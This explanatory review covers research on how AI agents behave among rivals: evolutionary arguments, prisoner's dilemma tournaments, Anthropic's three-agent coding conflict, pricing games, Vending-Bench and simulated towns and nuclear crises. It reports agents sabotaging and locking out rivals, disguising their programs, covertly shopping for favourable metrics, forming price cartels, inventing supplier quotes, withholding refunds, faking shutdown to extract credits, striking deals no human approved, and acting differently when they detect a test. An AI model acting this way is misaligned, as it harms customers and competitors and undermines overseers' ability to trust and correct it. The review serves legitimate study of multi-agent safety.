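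Correlation can also be negative and favour spite. This is one way to understand Schaffer's result. No agent meets itself, so a single attacker in a small group meets only restrained agents, while each restrained agent has a substantial chance of meeting the attacker. In a large population that chance is close to zero.

### Will competition breed selfish AI systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions: AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems spread further than others because they are more accurate, cheaper or harder to do without.

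Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own information at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend it to. For example, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will outperform the first whenever breaking the law is advantageous and goes unnoticed. Similarly, a company is more likely to keep a system that has become embedded in its daily work than one that is easy to switch off. Firms and armies that insist on the safer systems will fall behind those that don't.

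He concludes that most mechanisms that support cooperation would leave humans out. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, which is why people seldom make deals with ravens. Kinship would make AI systems favour one another. So his argument is mainly about AI systems and humans, and it doesn't imply that AI systems will fight among themselves. He does think that an agent may do better by competing with agents unlike itself, and that unchecked selection could produce AI systems in perpetual conflict. But he also says that hoarding power can make an agent less fit, and that a system obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession.

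In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems fit this definition because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

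They also list ways in which AI development differs from typical evolution. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small accidental ones, and companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, selection could well make them dangerous.

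Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, takes a similar view but looks more closely at training. An animal that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so all of an animal's abilities evolved to serve survival. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at its tasks, and the system's own persistence plays no part. Drexler compares the result to domestic animals, which people have bred to be useful and pleasing. He worries more that AI systems will become too good at pleasing people, as social media feeds already have. He acknowledges that models can learn a wish to survive from human writing, but regards it as a pattern that further training can change.

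Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeding in an appendix, where he argues that people who choose AI systems often do so under pressure. A company that picks the most competitive system because it would otherwise go out of business is formally in control, but competition in effect determines its choice. If it picks an unselfish system instead, another company may not. And by the time anyone notices a bad trait, people may depend on the system too much to replace it.

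Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also select for safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why this would favour selfishness in particular. *The Selfish Machine*, a separate essay by Boudry (2025), extends the argument to rival nations, since a government may want killer robots but would not want them to turn on it.

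This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will turn on their owners, but it gives much less reason to think they won't harm their owners' rivals. A crash harms the passengers who chose the vehicle, whereas an agent that sabotages a competitor's job harms someone who didn't choose the agent. The customer who did choose it may never find out, or may not mind. Boudry and Friederich mention that people have bred some dogs to be vicious towards everyone except their guardian, and that these dogs also count as domesticated. Selection by rival owners could produce competitive agents because such agents serve the people who select them.

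Much also depends on how those people test them. Suppose an operator has a restrained agent and an attacking one, cares only about finished work, and scores them by the original server payoffs. If the operator runs both on one server, the attacker scores 3 and the restrained agent 0, so the operator keeps the attacker. If the operator instead runs each alongside a copy of itself, the restrained agents score 4 each and the attackers 2 each, so the operator keeps the restrained one.

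Selection may also fail to remove selfish agents, because an agent that understood how people were choosing between systems could hide its selfishness until it was safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich object that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but the selfishness could come from something else, such as a badly chosen training reward, and deception would then protect it from selection.

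### A tournament with language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models through this kind of selection in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI. In each of five phases, all 24 agents played one another, and the most successful types then gained copies at the expense of the least successful. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each.

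In the matches Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, each player got 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player that defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. With these payoffs, the threat of lasting retaliation can sustain cooperation if there is at least an even chance of another round. The chance that a match would end after any given round was set at 10, 25 or 75 percent, so the threat could sustain cooperation in every setting except the 75 percent one.

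| Tournament | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player added each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
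| Three companies' models, 10% | 93% | 96% | 6 | 3 |

The seventh tournament had 20 agents: four copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a program that guessed its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Claude cooperated 96 percent of the time and ended with five copies. It was also the most likely to resume cooperating after an opponent had exploited it.

The models survived by cooperating most of the time when matches were likely to be long, and ruthlessness gave Gemini little advantage. When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini defected almost every time, while the OpenAI model kept cooperating. By the fourth phase, the only agents left were Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. They must have scored only about 1 point a round against one another, a third of what cooperators would have scored. Selection had lowered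 the whole population's scores, as it does with hawks when the prize exceeds the injury.

The smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and rounded to whole agents. With rounding, a type with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12 percent above average, and lost one only if it scored about 13 percent below. The 25 percent tournament with the newer models, in which no type gained or lost a copy, may therefore look more stable than it was. Claude gained a copy while the OpenAI model lost one, although they cooperated almost equally often.

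In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies. Like tit for tat, they tended to cooperate first and retaliate when provoked, and they were fairly generous afterwards. No type multiplied or died out in this tournament, but high scores against a varied field are roughly what a type would need to spread.

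All of these models were small or are now old. Selection also changed only the number of copies of each model, not how cooperative each one was. A more direct test of Hendrycks's prediction would require retraining the models between phases on the winners' play. In the tournament with the shortest matches, that would mean training them on defection.

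## What do AI systems do when they meet rivals?

Tournament players can choose only from the moves the organisers allow, but researchers have also put AI agents in settings where they can talk, trade, sabotage one another or ask a human for help. The most useful of these experiments is one Anthropic published in August 2026, because its instructions didn't mention rivals.

### Three agents and one program

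Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, it told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. A run lasted up to four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

The program could end up in only one language, so each agent kept finding that someone had interfered with its work. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another and protect their own work by locking rivals out of the machine, shutting down rivals' programs and disguising their own.

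Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked out the other two. In a settlement by passivity, two agents gave up. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or didn't settle. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In the truces, the agents often apologised, removed their sabotage, explained their instructions to one another and asked for a human to decide.

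With so many runs, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between models. But all the models were Claude models, and every agent met only copies of itself. Copies can predict one another fairly well, which should have made agreement easier, yet the older models mostly failed to agree.

### Rivals mistaken for enemies

The agents correctly saw that the others were getting in their way, but wrongly suspected that this was deliberate. Although they were rivals, none had started out wanting to harm the others. Once they began sabotaging each other, the obstruction did become deliberate, because an agent that locks another out is obstructing it on purpose, even if it only wants to keep its own work safe. The fight therefore had much in common with a security dilemma.

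A correct belief about the other agents would have changed what was worth trying, even though the three instructions would still have been incompatible. An agent has little reason to send a polite message if it thinks it is dealing with a vandal, but if it thinks a colleague has conflicting orders, it can ask whoever gave the orders. According to Anthropic, the agents that stopped fighting did so after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do and kept escalating.

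A model that suspects harmless colleagues can still believe a liar. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a model had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the model that any of them might. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Making a model more suspicious in general would help it doubt liars but would also make it suspect harmless colleagues more often.

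Suspicion can also persist after someone has explained the facts. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat. Each day the agents secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into their shared code. DeepSeek mistook untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out an agent that had suffered a technical fault, and let the vote stand after a human administrator confirmed the fault the next day. The agents had some reason to be wary, since any of them could have been the saboteur, but their wariness led them to see sabotage where there was none. These are anecdotes from an uncontrolled setting.

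### A contest instead of a fight

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to keep. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents let the Rust agent have the program.

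Accepting a contest like this can be sensible even for the likely losers. Suppose the chosen measures give the Rust agent a 60 percent chance of winning and the other two agents 20 percent each. Suppose also that the three would be equally strong in a fight, and that half of all fights leave nobody with a working program. Each agent would then have about a 17 percent chance of succeeding by fighting, so the two likely losers should accept the contest. If only a quarter of fights ended that way, each agent's chance would be 25 percent, and those two should refuse.

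It is harder to explain why the losers kept their word, since they could still fight, like the loser of the draw in Powell's argument about indivisible prizes. An agent that cared only about its assigned language would have started fighting again, so something else must have guided the losers, perhaps the disposition to keep agreements that Gauthier recommended.

The losing agents abandoned their instructions because of a deal that no human had approved, and their owners might object to that. Agents that make peace this way are using the same independence that makes them hard to supervise, a tension Anthropic notes. In many other truces, agents stopped to ask a human, which avoids the problem if a human is available.

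Anthropic doesn't conclude from the Mythos 5 results that more capable models are more peaceful. Its Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and it points out that a more capable agent can use force more quickly. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing its rivals' access, noted that this might harm "real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

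The best evidence of restraint comes from the runs in which an agent won by force and then gave its rivals their access back. The agent had already won, so weakness can't explain why it stopped. It may have cared about its rivals' instructions, or it may have expected a human to read the logs and disapprove. We can't tell which from the outcomes alone. The models also differ in both training and capability, so it isn't clear which produced the truces.

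### Competitors that agree not to compete

Anthropic also put between three and eight agents into a pricing game. They all bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers who meet only once undercut one another until the price is close to 10 and they make almost no profit.

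When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also make prices equal, but it would push them close to the wholesale price.

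None of this requires the sellers to be friendly. Suppose that $n$ sellers share the market equally at a high price, and that a seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole market's profit for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If $\delta$ is again the weight given to the next round, keeping to the agreement is at least as good when

$$\frac{1}{n(1-\delta)} \ge 1, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

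With three sellers, $\delta$ must be at least two-thirds, and with eight, at least seven-eighths. Rivals that are patient enough can therefore do better by not competing, while their customers pay higher prices.

Similar agents don't always reach an outcome that is good for them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. When agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth and couldn't coordinate, they flooded it with job requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

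Agents may also cooperate when their developers want them to work alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recounts how OpenAI agents in 2026 coordinated without being asked, through channels nobody had intended for that purpose. Anderson thinks developers face a difficult balance. Training agents to work under a coordinator may make them too ready to join a group, while training them to beat one another may produce conflict. Rewarding each agent for how much it seems to have contributed to a shared task would in effect give teammates a relative goal, and they may hide their work or claim credit for what others did.

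### Training and ruthlessness in a simulated market

The company Andon Labs tests models in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes instructions that tell the models they are competing and threaten the less profitable ones with shutdown. The models therefore start with the goal of earning more than their rivals.

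Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made up quotes from other suppliers, left customers' refunds unpaid and joined price cartels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, traces part of this conduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

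Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the new model behaved better but performed worse. It showed none of the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors seen earlier, although it still sometimes fixed prices and threatened a price war against rivals that departed from the agreed prices. In the Arena, it lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the solo test, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted prices about twice as high.

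Anthropic tried to teach the model to recognise fraud, which is defensive, but the model also became more likely to lie to a supplier or threaten a competitor, which is competitive. This doesn't show that teaching defence must lead to competition, because the same training also covered business skills, which could have caused the dishonesty. Anthropic is now trying to improve the model's business ability without losing the better conduct.

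The results don't show that an agent must be ruthless to win. In an earlier Arena match, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices and paying its refunds, though it did join price cartels. Some of Opus 4.8's losses had nothing to do with ethics, as it often left its machine nearly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, perhaps because it compressed its memory less often, but it still didn't match Opus 4.7.

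The improvement did not continue in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. When it shared an Arena match with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, neither of those models started any price collusion, but Fable 5 did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting a record for the vending simulation, with an average final balance of $11,182.

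### Five towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five simulated towns for the company Emergence AI. An agent's task in these towns was much less clear than it is in a market. Each town had ten agents, which had to earn energy to stay alive. They could talk, publish articles, give one another credits and vote on laws. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade this. The agents had roles, such as scientist or mediator, but no town had an overall goal.

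Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*. The deceptions are cases that Akkil and colleagues checked against the town's records.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors after 15 days | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
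| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

Each row describes one run. Akkil and colleagues ran every town several times and report that the general pattern held but the numbers varied. So the difference between the Claude and Gemini towns is probably real, but the exact figure of 683 is unreliable. Most of the models were cheaper, faster versions rather than each company's best.

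The GPT-5 Mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The Gemini agents all survived, even though they committed crimes throughout. Both the Grok and Gemini towns averaged about 46 crimes a day, so the Grok town looks less violent only because it ended so soon.

The Claude town was also less harmonious than its crime count suggests. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes it as a largely stable democratic society. But it had more confirmed deceptions than any other town, even without 11 further cases that the agents had declared to be experiments. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it some, while its account showed that it had credits to spare. These agents broke no rule against violence or theft, but they did try to gain at one another's expense.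 (The Grok agents made about twenty-five offers to buy votes, and only one such trade went through.)

In the mixed town, agents could behave differently than they had when every agent ran on the same model. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules against violence, theft and arson.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
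| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI emphasises the last row, suggesting that a safe agent can learn bad habits from its neighbours. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. Grok's change is much larger and in the opposite direction, which fits the idea that calmer neighbours restrained it. But only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, and they had different roles, so the change could be partly due to chance.

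The model alone doesn't explain much of what happened in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 crimes to individual agents there. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of them, and the third committed only three. The company announced a higher total of 352, perhaps because the two counts cover different runs or different acts. Crime in the town rose steeply and then levelled off. The simpler explanation for this is that seven of the ten agents had died, though Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint.

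One agent in the study, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This is only one case, but it does not fit well with the expectation that agents will protect themselves whatever their other goals are.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Agents behaved most aggressively in the setting that gave them the strongest reasons to. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose what to do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that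 made the choice knew it was an accident.

No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, conflict sped up, the opposite of what believers in deterrence would hope. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines strongly affected the results. Against other models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It tended to be passive in games without a deadline, but became willing to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which a known last round removes the reason for restraint, though there were few games.

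Every game also had a winner. Eighteen of the 21 ended in a knockout, and whichever side was ahead at the end won the rest. A model that withdrew would therefore have lost, whereas two real governments can both be better off if they step back from a war. The models' refusal to withdraw may reflect the scoring more than how they would treat a rival outside a game. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

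### Would the agents behave this way outside a test?

A model playing a national leader may be drawing on what people have written about nuclear crises, and one running a vending machine may be playing a ruthless businessman. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. Sometimes this seemed to make misconduct easier to justify, since no real person would suffer. At other times the model avoided collusion because the simulation might punish it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had explained its good conduct by saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If Opus 4.8 held back mainly to avoid a penalty, it might not hold back where it expected none.

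Role-play can also make an agent gentler than instructed. In the AI Village's egg game, some agents were so used to being helpful that they could barely play a saboteur, and others revealed their role in the group chat.

Anthropic's system card offers some evidence on how much this awareness matters. Opus 4.8 could easily distinguish many simulated tests from records of real use. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour changed only modestly. That is reassuring about those tests, but they mostly examined how one model treats its users, and behaviour could differ in a contest between several agents.

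The experiment with three languages is less open to this objection than the others. The agents were doing ordinary programming work on real virtual machines, nobody had cast them as enemies, and Anthropic had already seen something similar in real use. Its main limitation is that Anthropic assigned the incompatible goals, so we can't infer from it how often such conflicts will arise. That will depend largely on how carefully people divide up the work, and two companies that send agents to the same system may not know about each other.
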